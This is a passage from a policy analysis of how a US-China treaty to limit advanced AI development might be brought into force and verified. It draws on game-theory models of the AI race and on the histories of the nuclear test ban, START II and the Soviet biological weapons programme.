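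A clause that requires all ten ratifications discourages refusal if the other nine countries keep to it, because a country that refuses then loses its own gain of 30. But after a refusal the other nine might drop the requirement, since they could still make their own cuts and gain 26 each. The country that refused would then gain 36, so any country that foresaw this would be tempted to refuse.

In a treaty between the United States and China, Washington's threat to stay out unless Beijing joins is more believable because there are so few parties. If Beijing refuses, Washington gets 0.6 by pausing alone and 1.0 by racing, so Beijing has no reason to expect Washington to drop the condition and pause anyway. The threat would stop being believable if American leaders came to think that pausing alone was safer than racing, but then they would hardly need the condition.

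The right threshold is harder to choose when governments don't know each other's preferences. Black, Levi and de Meza studied that case in *Creating a Good Atmosphere* (1993). A higher threshold makes each ratification more likely to decide whether the treaty takes effect, so countries are less tempted to leave the work to others. But it also makes failure more likely, because one unwilling country may block the treaty. If each country independently had an 80% chance of wanting the treaty, the chance that all the required parties wanted it would be 64% with two parties and only 11% with ten.

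In *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (2009), Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice model countries that first set the minimum number of signatories a treaty needs to take effect, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their emissions. In equilibrium, enough countries sign to meet the minimum, and the rest stay out. Countries that plan to stay out still vote for the minimum because they benefit from the signatories' lower emissions. Similarly, an AI treaty that took effect only if both the United States and China joined might win support from other governments, since they would share in the lower risk of catastrophe and perhaps give up very little.

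Laboratory evidence also suggests that people will offer restraint if others do the same. In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism* (2018), Reischmann and Oechssler let participants in a repeated experiment offer to contribute to a shared good if at least a chosen number of people in the group contributed. They found more contributions under this arrangement than under the usual one, in which each person simply decides whether to contribute. In a group of two, an offer to contribute "if at least two of us do" is the same as a mutual accession condition. But the experimenters carried out every offer whose condition was met, so participants could not break their offers. The result is therefore relevant to whether governments would join a treaty but does not show whether they would comply with it.

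In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon argued that the prospect of a long future relationship makes an agreement between states easier to enforce but harder to reach. A state that cheats has more to lose, but states also bargain harder because they will live with the terms for longer.

This does not show up in the accession game because the game contains only one treaty. Suppose instead that the payoffs arrive every year and that there are two possible ceilings. One gives the United States 2.7 and China 2.3, and the other gives them the reverse. Both countries prefer either ceiling to racing, which gives each of them 1.0. If China could win its favoured ceiling by holding out for one year, it would give up 1.3 in that year and gain 0.4 in each later year. Waiting would be worthwhile if China expected the arrangement to matter for more than about four years.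 The mutual condition does not discourage holding out, and may encourage it by making refusal safe.

### Which game the AI race resembles

A mutual condition can bring both countries into a treaty in either game. Without the threat of punishment, though, they have a reason to comply only if mutual restraint is worth more to them than an unanswered breakout. Researchers disagree about which is worth more. They usually argue about it in terms of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental work, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace people in most or all of it.

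Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that advocates of racing make: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. If so, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's institutions. A government that cares above all about survival should therefore prefer that nobody build the system.

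In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative example, a government gets 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races while its rival holds back, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. (Their printed table matches their text only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a government should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. They also discuss a promise to cooperate if the other side does, which is close to a mutual accession condition. They doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake, so they rely on verification to build confidence.

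Katzke and Futerman need to show that pushing ahead is a bad bet even for a country whose rival has stopped, not just that a mutual race is terrible. In Gan's game, each country loses 1.5 if both race instead of pausing, yet a breakout is still worth more than mutual restraint. Loss of control and domestic tyranny do threaten a country that develops the system alone. In Gan's formula, a breakout becomes worth less than mutual restraint if the risk of catastrophe when one country advances alone is above 34%, rather than the assumed 20%. The disagreement about the game is therefore largely about that risk and how much winning is worth.

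The danger of attack is the most doubtful part of the case. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. They allow that a government might risk war if it could see its rival's systems rapidly improving themselves. Without the fear of attack, a breakout looks safer to the country attempting it, which moves the game back toward a prisoner's dilemma.

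*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives an exact condition for when the race switches between a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*, and a coordination game of the assurance type if it is less than *c*.

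Suppose *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2. Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, which is worth 0.3 × (10 − 2) = 2.4. If the shared loss from acceleration is 2, accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the loss is 3, each country prefers caution as long as the other is cautious. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country adds no risk by following a rival that has already accelerated. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

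They also model a race of many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and smaller returns from ordinary AI until it does. If AGI is probably far off, those returns can outweigh the prize for being first. With a shared cost of 2 and a 10% chance of arrival each round, two countries that each settle on one pace until AGI arrives can sustain caution if it yields about 0.04 more per round than accelerating would. This favours an early treaty, although few governments would restrict their laboratories to prevent something they thought was decades away. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

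*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, compares two choices. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one country builds it alone, that country either wins or causes a catastrophe for everyone. The race becomes a stag hunt once catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh the attraction of winning. The probability must be above 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, above 10% if it is nine times as bad, and above 1% if it is 99 times as bad. A reader objected that a leader might value winning much more in the hope that superintelligence would prevent their death from old age. The essay's author replied that most government decision-makers are not taking this into account.

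The essay also correctly points out that the harm of losing the race does not affect which game it is, but that harm does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause. If winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, with a 20% risk of catastrophe, the game is a stag hunt, and a country should pause if the chance that its rival will pause is above 44%. If losing is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 62%. American officials who dread losing to China could therefore agree that the race is a stag hunt and still refuse to pause first.

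Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) studies tamper-resistant devices that could verify how AI chips are used. It also calculates how likely a cheater must be to win the resulting race for cheating to be worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie value mutual restraint at 1, winning at 1.5, and both defeat and catastrophe at 0. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and inspectors would have to catch violations almost at once. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat by a human rival to destruction by AI, and that counting this difference could make cheating more tempting. They treat the decision to join as another round of the same game. For evenly matched countries, staying outside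 and racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.68, which is less than the 1 from mutual restraint, so both would rather join.

Other models suggest that the answer can depend on how dangerous the states think the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose either to race, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. When the states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome if they think the harm from a catastrophe would be not too large compared with the benefit of winning safely. If they expect greater harm, each will pause only if it trusts the other to pause too. If they expect still greater harm, each pauses whatever the other does, so a mutual condition would add nothing and might delay a pause that both would have made anyway. A smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain,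 and so can uncertainty about whether either side could build superintelligence at all.

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing open letters from researchers and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. This is weak evidence for their claim because the model's payoffs are those of governments, and neither American voters nor researchers decide what risks the Chinese government will accept.

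*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which both countries race to AGI even though each expects a net loss, because being first is still better than being second. It argues that voluntary pauses are unlikely to help, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. The same objection applies to a mutual condition once the treaty is in force, because the condition no longer affects what a cheater gains. This objection is decisive in a prisoner's dilemma but weaker in an assurance game, where a government may comply without any change in the payoffs if it becomes confident enough that its rival will too.

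Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) note in *Against racing to AGI* that the case for racing assumes that some other country is racing or soon will be. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If the game is an assurance game, better evidence that China is not racing could be enough to persuade Washington to hold back, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma it would only show Washington that its own breakout would probably go unanswered.

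The two governments may also see different games. Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is consistent with valuing a win highly, while Xi has spoken publicly about the danger of losing control of AI. These remarks are slight evidence of what either would do in secret. But suppose that Washington values a breakout at 3.2 and Beijing values one at 2.0. Both would ratify under a mutual condition. Washington would then gain by cheating whether or not Beijing complied. Beijing would be willing to comply if Washington did, but if it understood Washington's incentive, it would cheat too, because cheating would then be worth 1.0 to it and complying only 0.6.

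## When each required party can block the treaty

A clause that keeps a treaty from binding the United States or China until both have joined also lets either country block the treaty by doing nothing. Economists call this a holdout problem. A party whose consent is required can delay the deal or demand much of what the deal is worth to everyone else. It can also stay out because it dislikes the deal and blame another party's absence.

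Gan's game shows how a demand can block a treaty that both sides want. Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from joint restraint and 1.0 from racing. Suppose Beijing says it will ratify only if Washington lifts some chip controls, which would lower Washington's payoff by 0.8. Washington would still get 1.7 by agreeing, more than it would get from racing. But Beijing may be bluffing. If Washington refuses, it gets 2.5 if Beijing ratifies anyway and 1.0 if it doesn't, so refusing has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a bluff is above about 47%. If Washington refuses and Beijing wasn't bluffing, the two keep racing, although both would have preferred the treaty with the concession.

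A government that dislikes the treaty can block it without making any demands. If Beijing has promised to ratify once Washington does, and the Senate never votes, nobody learns whether Beijing meant it. An American president who doesn't want the treaty can likewise point to the fact that Beijing hasn't ratified.

### What a conditional promise is worth

A government that says "We will join if they join" is promising to make a choice later. When its rival ratifies, no law obliges the government to ratify too, even if it has signed the treaty. It will ratify if it then prefers the treaty to no treaty, but in that case it would probably have done so without the promise. Breaking the promise would be embarrassing, but governments can usually find a reason to wait.

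The rival therefore learns little from the promise alone. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing would ratify. A willing government would make the promise, but perhaps nine in ten unwilling ones would too, since they give up nothing by promising while the Senate looks unlikely to act. Hearing the promise should raise Washington's estimate only to about 53%. A step that required some sacrifice would be more informative. If eight in ten willing governments would take the step and only two in ten unwilling ones would, seeing Beijing take it should raise the estimate from 50% to 80%.

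One such step is to ratify first but suspend the legal effect until the rival ratifies. Delegates negotiating the nuclear test ban in 1996 discussed a version of this, according to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), a history by a researcher who reported on the talks from Geneva. A state would ratify on the condition that the treaty did not bind it until "State X" had also ratified. Nobody formally proposed the idea. Its weakness is that a government can withdraw its ratification before the treaty enters into force, as Russia later did with the test ban.

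Two governments could also place their signed instruments in escrow with a neutral government or the UN Secretary-General, with written instructions to deposit both as soon as both had arrived. In 1969 Washington and Moscow signed their instruments for the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, but each then kept its own for fourteen weeks and could have kept it longer. Escrow would remove most of that discretion, but it would do little to persuade a government that had not yet decided to join.

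Public legislation might persuade Beijing. Congress could pass rules to enforce a training ceiling on American companies, and the Senate could consent to ratification, with both taking effect on the day China ratified. Beijing would then know that Washington had already cleared its hardest obstacle. A matching Chinese law would reassure Washington less, because China's legislature, the National People's Congress, rarely resists the leadership and could repeal the law as easily as it passed it. Washington would learn more from a Chinese law that made developers register large training runs immediately, because Beijing would bear that burden whether or not the treaty followed.

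### Why the test ban needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty allowed. It opened for signature on 24 September 1996 and has still not entered into force. According to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*, all 44 states listed in the treaty's Annex 2 must ratify it first.

Most of the governments that negotiated the test ban treaty in the Conference on Disarmament, which meets in Geneva and decides by consensus, would have accepted an easier rule for bringing it into force. Johnson records that Japan suggested 30 ratifications from any states, and Australia and Indonesia 60. Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). But Britain, Russia and China insisted that the test ban must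 also bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which had nuclear capabilities and had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The British ambassador, Michael Weston, argued that a simple number would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join.

That made eight states whose consent the strict camp wanted. In March 1996 the British delegation suggested a formula that covered only those eight. India and Israel objected that it singled them out, while Egypt, Japan and South Africa feared that it would give the three outsiders a recognised nuclear status. The drafters then looked for a neutral description that would include the eight without naming them. In May the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 37 states due to host important monitoring facilities, and India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network. The final list consists of the states that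 were members of the Conference on 18 June 1996, that took part in its 1996 session, and that the International Atomic Energy Agency listed as having power or research reactors.

The attempt to avoid offence thus gave a veto to each of 36 states whose consent the strict camp had not thought essential. Most of them ratified, but Egypt, Iran and North Korea have not, and they are three of the nine states whose ratifications are now missing.

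India had warned for months that it would not join without a timetable for nuclear disarmament, which the five recognised nuclear powers would never have accepted. It argued that a test ban alone would freeze their advantage. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, said in July that governments insisting on India's ratification did not want the treaty to enter into force. In August India blocked the text in the Conference. Australia then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, and Ghose said that India would never sign.

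According to Johnson's reconstruction, Britain reasoned that a strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Pakistan voted for the text but did not sign, and India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The American analyst George Perkovich had warned in June 1996 that making the treaty's entry into force depend on India was self-defeating if India was unlikely to join.

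The negotiators did make a concession to win China's signature. After Ramaker had declared the talks over, the United States agreed to reopen the text for China, which wanted on-site inspections to require at least 30 votes in the treaty's executive council. India's proposals did not get the same consideration, because the other governments still hoped China would sign but had largely given up on India. India's legal veto therefore won it no concessions, even though the veto could hold up the treaty indefinitely.

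### Washington, Beijing and Moscow

President Bill Clinton was the first leader to sign the test ban. Ratification needed a two-thirds majority in the Senate, which rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48 on 13 October 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could verify the ban and feared that American warheads would become unreliable without tests. The entry rule meant that the treaty could not bind the United States before Russia and China, but this did not answer either objection. Barack Obama promised in 2009 to seek ratification but never brought the treaty to a vote.

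China signed the CTBT on the first day and sent it to the National People's Congress around 2000. It has called for early entry into force ever since, but has not ratified the treaty. In *Options to facilitate CTBT Entry into Force*, written in 2013, Johnson (2018) describes asking officials in Beijing why. They told her that some legislators had raised genuine security concerns, but that China would be ready to ratify as soon as American ratification was certain. Beijing had considered ratifying first to help the treaty's supporters in Washington, but decided against it because it feared that American politicians would accept the concession and give nothing in return. Chinese officials thought this had happened to Russia, which ratified in 2000.

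This is about as clear a statement of a mutual accession condition as a government is likely to give, but it is hard to know how much to believe it. China stopped testing in July 1996 and has taken part in the treaty's preparatory organisation, which suggests that it can accept the ban. But it had carried out only 45 tests, against more than a thousand by the United States, so a permanent ban would preserve a large American lead in testing experience. The officials were speaking privately to a campaigner for the treaty, when a two-thirds majority in the US Senate looked unlikely, so they could have given the same answer whether or not China intended to ratify.

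China had some reason to fear ratifying first. Russia's ratification did not persuade the Senate to approve the treaty, and China's might not have either, since opponents' main arguments concerned verification and the American arsenal. But China's ratification would have had no legal effect until the United States and the other remaining required states ratified. China would have given up the leverage of withholding ratification, which had gained it nothing from the Senate since 1999.

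Other states have also set conditions. Indian officials told Johnson that reopening their debate was pointless until the United States and China had ratified. Pakistan said it would sign once India did, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Egypt and Israel linked their ratifications to peace in the Middle East. Even if the United States ratified, and China, India and Pakistan each had an 80% chance of following the one before, there would be only about a 51% chance of all three joining.

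Some of these conditions may be attempts to gain something in return for ratifying. Johnson heard suggestions in India that Pakistan might hold out for economic or political benefits, probably from Washington, and thought Israel might trade its ratification for other security gains. Governments can also offer benefits to opponents at home. Johnson writes that the Obama administration promised a reported $85 billion to the American nuclear laboratories and related programmes to win Republican votes for New START, a separate treaty with Russia, but still didn't win over the most vocal opponents. Once the laboratories had received the money, they had less reason to support a test ban in exchange for more.

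Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, 23 years after ratifying it without waiting for the United States. President Vladimir Putin presented the change as matching the position of the United States, which had signed but not ratified. The reasoning behind a mutual accession condition can therefore also lead a government to withdraw a ratification it has already given. Russia kept its signature, and Russian officials said they would not conduct a nuclear test unless the United States did.

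By the end of August 2026 the test ban treaty had 179 ratifications, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 required ratifications were missing. The United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but had no ratification in place, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. Robert Floyd, who heads the treaty's organisation, wants Washington, Beijing and Moscow to ratify together, according to AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). That would remove each country's main excuse for not ratifying, but the treaty still could not enter into force without the other six.

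Meanwhile, the three governments dispute whether they still observe the ban in practice. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and said he had told the Pentagon to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, replied that Moscow would resume testing only if Washington did so first, AP reports. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) quotes specialists who expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up. Each government's restraint already depends on what it believes the others are doing, although no treaty in force connects them.

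On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion underground in Nevada. The agency in charge of American nuclear warheads said the experiment would help it detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). The explosion imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock waves. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to American allegations that China tests in this way. Washington had still not said clearly whether it would resume nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*.

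### What the test ban achieved without entering into force

The signatories built the monitoring system without waiting for the missing ratifications. A preparatory organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network that detects shock waves in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles and gases. The designers aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, about a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and expected the combined methods would often detect smaller ones.

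North Korea's nuclear test on 9 October 2006 was the network's first real trial. Johnson recounts that signatories received an automatic analysis of the ​explosion's time, place and size within two hours, based on data from more than 20 stations, although the network was only about 60% complete. The organisation could not send inspectors, because the treaty allows on-site inspections only after it enters into force. Until the remaining required states ratify, the organisation lacks the tool best suited to settling the current dispute over very small tests.

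AP quotes Floyd as saying that countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen afterwards, six of them by North Korea. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), a blog post from an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons, notes that North Korea has not tested since 2017. Not all of this decline is due to the treaty. The Soviet Union had stopped testing in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both could later rely on computer simulations and a large stock of old test data. But Johnson says that weapons scientists in several nuclear-armed countries would have liked more tests and might have got them without the treaty. India and Pakistan, which never signed, also declared moratoria after their tests in 1998.

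An AI treaty could copy the part of this that worked by having signatories pay for an inspection body before anyone ratifies. However, the United States and China already receive the network's data and benefit from other countries' restraint, so they would gain less by ratifying than if those benefits depended on entry into force.

### START II, with two required parties

Even a treaty between only two countries can fail to take effect, because either one can block it. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed START II, the sequel to START I, in January 1993. The new treaty would have cut each side to between 3,000 and 3,500 long-range warheads and banned land-based missiles that carry several warheads for separate targets. Neither government would be bound until the two had exchanged instruments of ratification.

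The US Senate consented to START II in January 1996 by 87 votes to 4. Russia's lower house, the Duma, held off for four more years, partly in protest at NATO's enlargement and at American bombing in Iraq and Yugoslavia. The delay made the 2003 deadline for the cuts impractical, so in 1997 the two governments agreed to extend it to 2007. They also signed agreements on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which tightly limited defences against long-range missiles. These specified which former Soviet republics had inherited the treaty and which shorter-range defences it allowed.

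The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000, but its ratification law barred Russia from exchanging instruments of ratification until the United States had approved both the extension and the missile-defence agreements. Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to abandon the 1972 treaty. The United States withdrew from that treaty on 13 June 2002. Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself under any obligation from START II, which never took effect even though both legislatures had voted for it.

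Russia had a military reason for its condition. Missiles with several warheads were its cheapest way to overwhelm American defences, so giving them up was safer if those defences stayed limited. The condition also suited deputies who disliked START II, since they could vote for the treaty while expecting the Senate to reject what the condition required. Arms reductions continued after the failure. In May 2002 Presidents George W. Bush and Putin signed a treaty with lower ceilings, but it did not ban missiles with several warheads, and Russia kept them.

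A Chinese ratification law could work the same way. It might approve a ceiling on training runs but forbid the exchange of instruments until Washington removed its chip controls. Beijing could then say it had accepted the treaty and blame Washington for the delay.

### Would a looser rule have worked better?

Defenders of the strict entry rule argue that an easier one would have left the decisive states outside. If the test ban had needed only 65 ratifications, it would have entered into force around the turn of the century, mostly among countries without nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an easier rule, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it.

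The strict rule left the decisive states outside too, and it prevented inspections for all the other states. Johnson argues that a treaty in force attracts latecomers, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty attracted France and China in 1992. The Chemical Weapons Convention had no required parties, and the Clinton administration won over the Senate in April 1997 partly by warning that the United States would lose posts and influence if the convention took effect without it. That pressure works only if the treaty can take effect without the reluctant state. It probably would not have changed enough votes on the test ban in 1999, because senators objected to the ban itself.

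It is also unclear how many governments really needed the strict rule. A former American official told Johnson that Russia had privately suggested that, if the Geneva talks failed, the five recognised nuclear powers should conclude the treaty among themselves and then open it to others. If his memory was right, Moscow would have accepted a treaty without India even while its ambassador was publicly refusing one. Ramaker gave way without knowing this.

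States can change or bypass a list of required parties after agreeing to it. Carlson (2019) considers a new treaty, an amendment and a waiver of Annex 2. States that have ratified could also agree to apply the test ban provisionally among themselves, as Johnson proposed. These options let willing states go ahead without the rest, which makes some sense for a test ban with 179 ratifications. They would not save a training ceiling that either the United States or China had refused, because the other would then be restraining itself alone.

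A list of two required states has 42 fewer possible vetoes than a list of 44, but each remaining veto is harder to work around. With 44, a reluctant government can justify waiting by pointing to any of the others that have not ratified. With two, Beijing can no longer cite Washington's absence once Washington has ratified, and its refusal is obvious. This favours ratifying first, provided that the government that does so can bear the political consequences and the loss of leverage. Until one of them ratifies, however, both can keep promising to follow the other without either promise being tested.

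## Secret violation after both have joined

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had the same kind of entry rule as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It needed 22 ratifications, including those of its three depositaries, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union. All three deposited their ratifications on 26 March 1975, and the convention entered into force that day, so it never bound one superpower without the other. Its members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union was already doing all three when it ratified, and continued until it dissolved.

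### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) says Soviet leaders decided to start a second, far larger programme between 1969 and 1971, when they accepted that genetic engineering could produce bacteria and viruses better suited to war than natural ones. A top-secret decree of 1971 created Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a commercial organisation. Because the convention was about to make this work illegal, officials classified it even more highly than the nuclear programme.

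The best-known figures for the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme come from Kanatjan Alibekov, later Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director for science, who defected in 1992. By his account, reported in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, about 70,000 scientists and technicians worked on biological weapons. Some 40,000 worked for Biopreparat, roughly 15,000 for the Defence Ministry, and about 10,000 for the Ministry of Agriculture, which developed weapons against crops and livestock. The Federation of American Scientists also cites a lower estimate of more than 40,000 workers at 47 or more sites. Soviet documents that might settle the number remain secret.

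Western governments missed most of this for 14 years after the convention took effect. The convention provided no inspectors. A member that suspected another of a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The US government asked what had happened, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat, an explanation that some Western scientists found plausible for years.

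In 1989, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His account showed that the programme was ten times as large as British and American intelligence had estimated. According to an obituary in The Guardian (2001), his disclosures led President George H. W. Bush and prime ministers Margaret Thatcher and John Major to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to stop, though the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* says the work continued under the Russian Federation at least into the 1990s. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have again denied that the Soviet Union broke the convention.

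Some Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and journalists watched the United States destroy its stocks. In August 1972 American officials showed the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, a former weapons centre that was becoming a cancer laboratory. He complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued, and the theory in Moscow was that it had moved to universities and private companies. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew this was false, so the suspicion may have been partly a pretext. But a tour of a closed laboratory could not have disproved it, because a government that opens every site its rival asks to see may still have others.

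Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001, after more than six years of talks, the United States rejected the draft agreement, arguing that inspections would fail to catch cheats while exposing American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

### When inspection is dangerous

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build a general theory on the second of those complaints. They argue that a state can prove it is complying by admitting enough inspectors, so fear of cheating cannot fully explain why rivals so seldom limit their weapons. But inspectors also see things unrelated to the treaty that would help an enemy.

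In one model, a state may arm in secret while another watches it. The watching state rewards restraint and withdraws the reward if it discovers cheating. Suppose the reward is worth 5 to the cheat, a new weapon is worth 20, and each attempt to build one costs 0.5 and has a 10% chance of success. If future payoffs count as much as present ones, an attempt is worth 10% of 20, minus 0.5, or 1.5. To deter it, the chance of punishment must be at least 1.5/5, or 30%. Successful attempts are always discovered, which accounts for 10 of those percentage points, so inspectors must catch at least 22% of failed attempts. If the weapon is worth 40, they must catch at least 67%.

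Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. A second condition, the security requirement, sets a maximum. The more inspectors learn, the more the state that sent them would gain by attacking or building up its own forces, and at some point it would gain more from using that knowledge than from keeping the deal. If it reaches that point with access that catches 40% of attempts, the two states can agree to ban the weapon worth 20 but not the one worth 40. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, because the inspected state would lose nothing by admitting more inspectors.

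Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is the clearest of these cases. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. The worst disputes concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding weapons work and guarding Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took this obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

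Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them. Checking air forces would have required inspections, because factories that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. Britain refused such inspections partly out of embarrassment at its weakness. A minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors reported how few weapons Britain had.

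The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the problem. The United States first demanded inspections of any missile-related site at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled on narrower access, and American engineers devised a sensor to detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both governments knew that some violations might go undetected.

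The Iraqi recordings and British cabinet papers are good evidence because the officials were not addressing the public. The theory is harder to test where officials only claimed that inspections would be dangerous. During the INF talks, Soviet leaders concluded that their own generals had opposed inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Domestic politics may also help a deal. A book by Vaynman, summarised in New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

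### Data centres, model weights and chips

Like battleships, the largest AI data centres take a long time to build, and they use so much electricity that satellites and power records can help a rival find them. What happens inside is much harder to observe from a distance. The same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions with a permitted one, just as the interwar factories could make airliners or bombers. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* describes the general dilemma of governments that want to restrict a technology's military uses without giving up its valuable civilian ones.

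To check what the chips are doing, inspectors would need access to sites that hold other secrets. The most valuable of these are the model weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. An inspector might also learn how a company trains its models, which military agencies use the building, or where a saboteur could cut off its power or cooling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept the risk of such leaks in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

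The two governments would fear inspections for different reasons. American companies lead in AI, so Washington has more to lose from stolen model weights. Beijing might worry more about a count of its chips. Washington could use an accurate count to learn how well its export controls were working, how many chips Chinese firms had obtained despite them, and how far China's domestic production lagged. Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to threaten closed states more than open ones, because less is already public about closed states.

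A trusted third party could reduce the danger by reporting only whether each side had complied. But both governments would have to believe that the other's spies could not penetrate it, and the inspections in Iraq give them reason to doubt that. Rivals can also inspect each other directly, as Argentina and Brazil have done at their nuclear sites since the early 1990s, although neither was protecting a lead comparable to that of the American AI companies.

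### How much monitoring deters a breakout

Gan asks how good monitoring must be and whether two governments would pay for it. His calculation uses the earlier payoffs of 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 0.6 for restraint alone.

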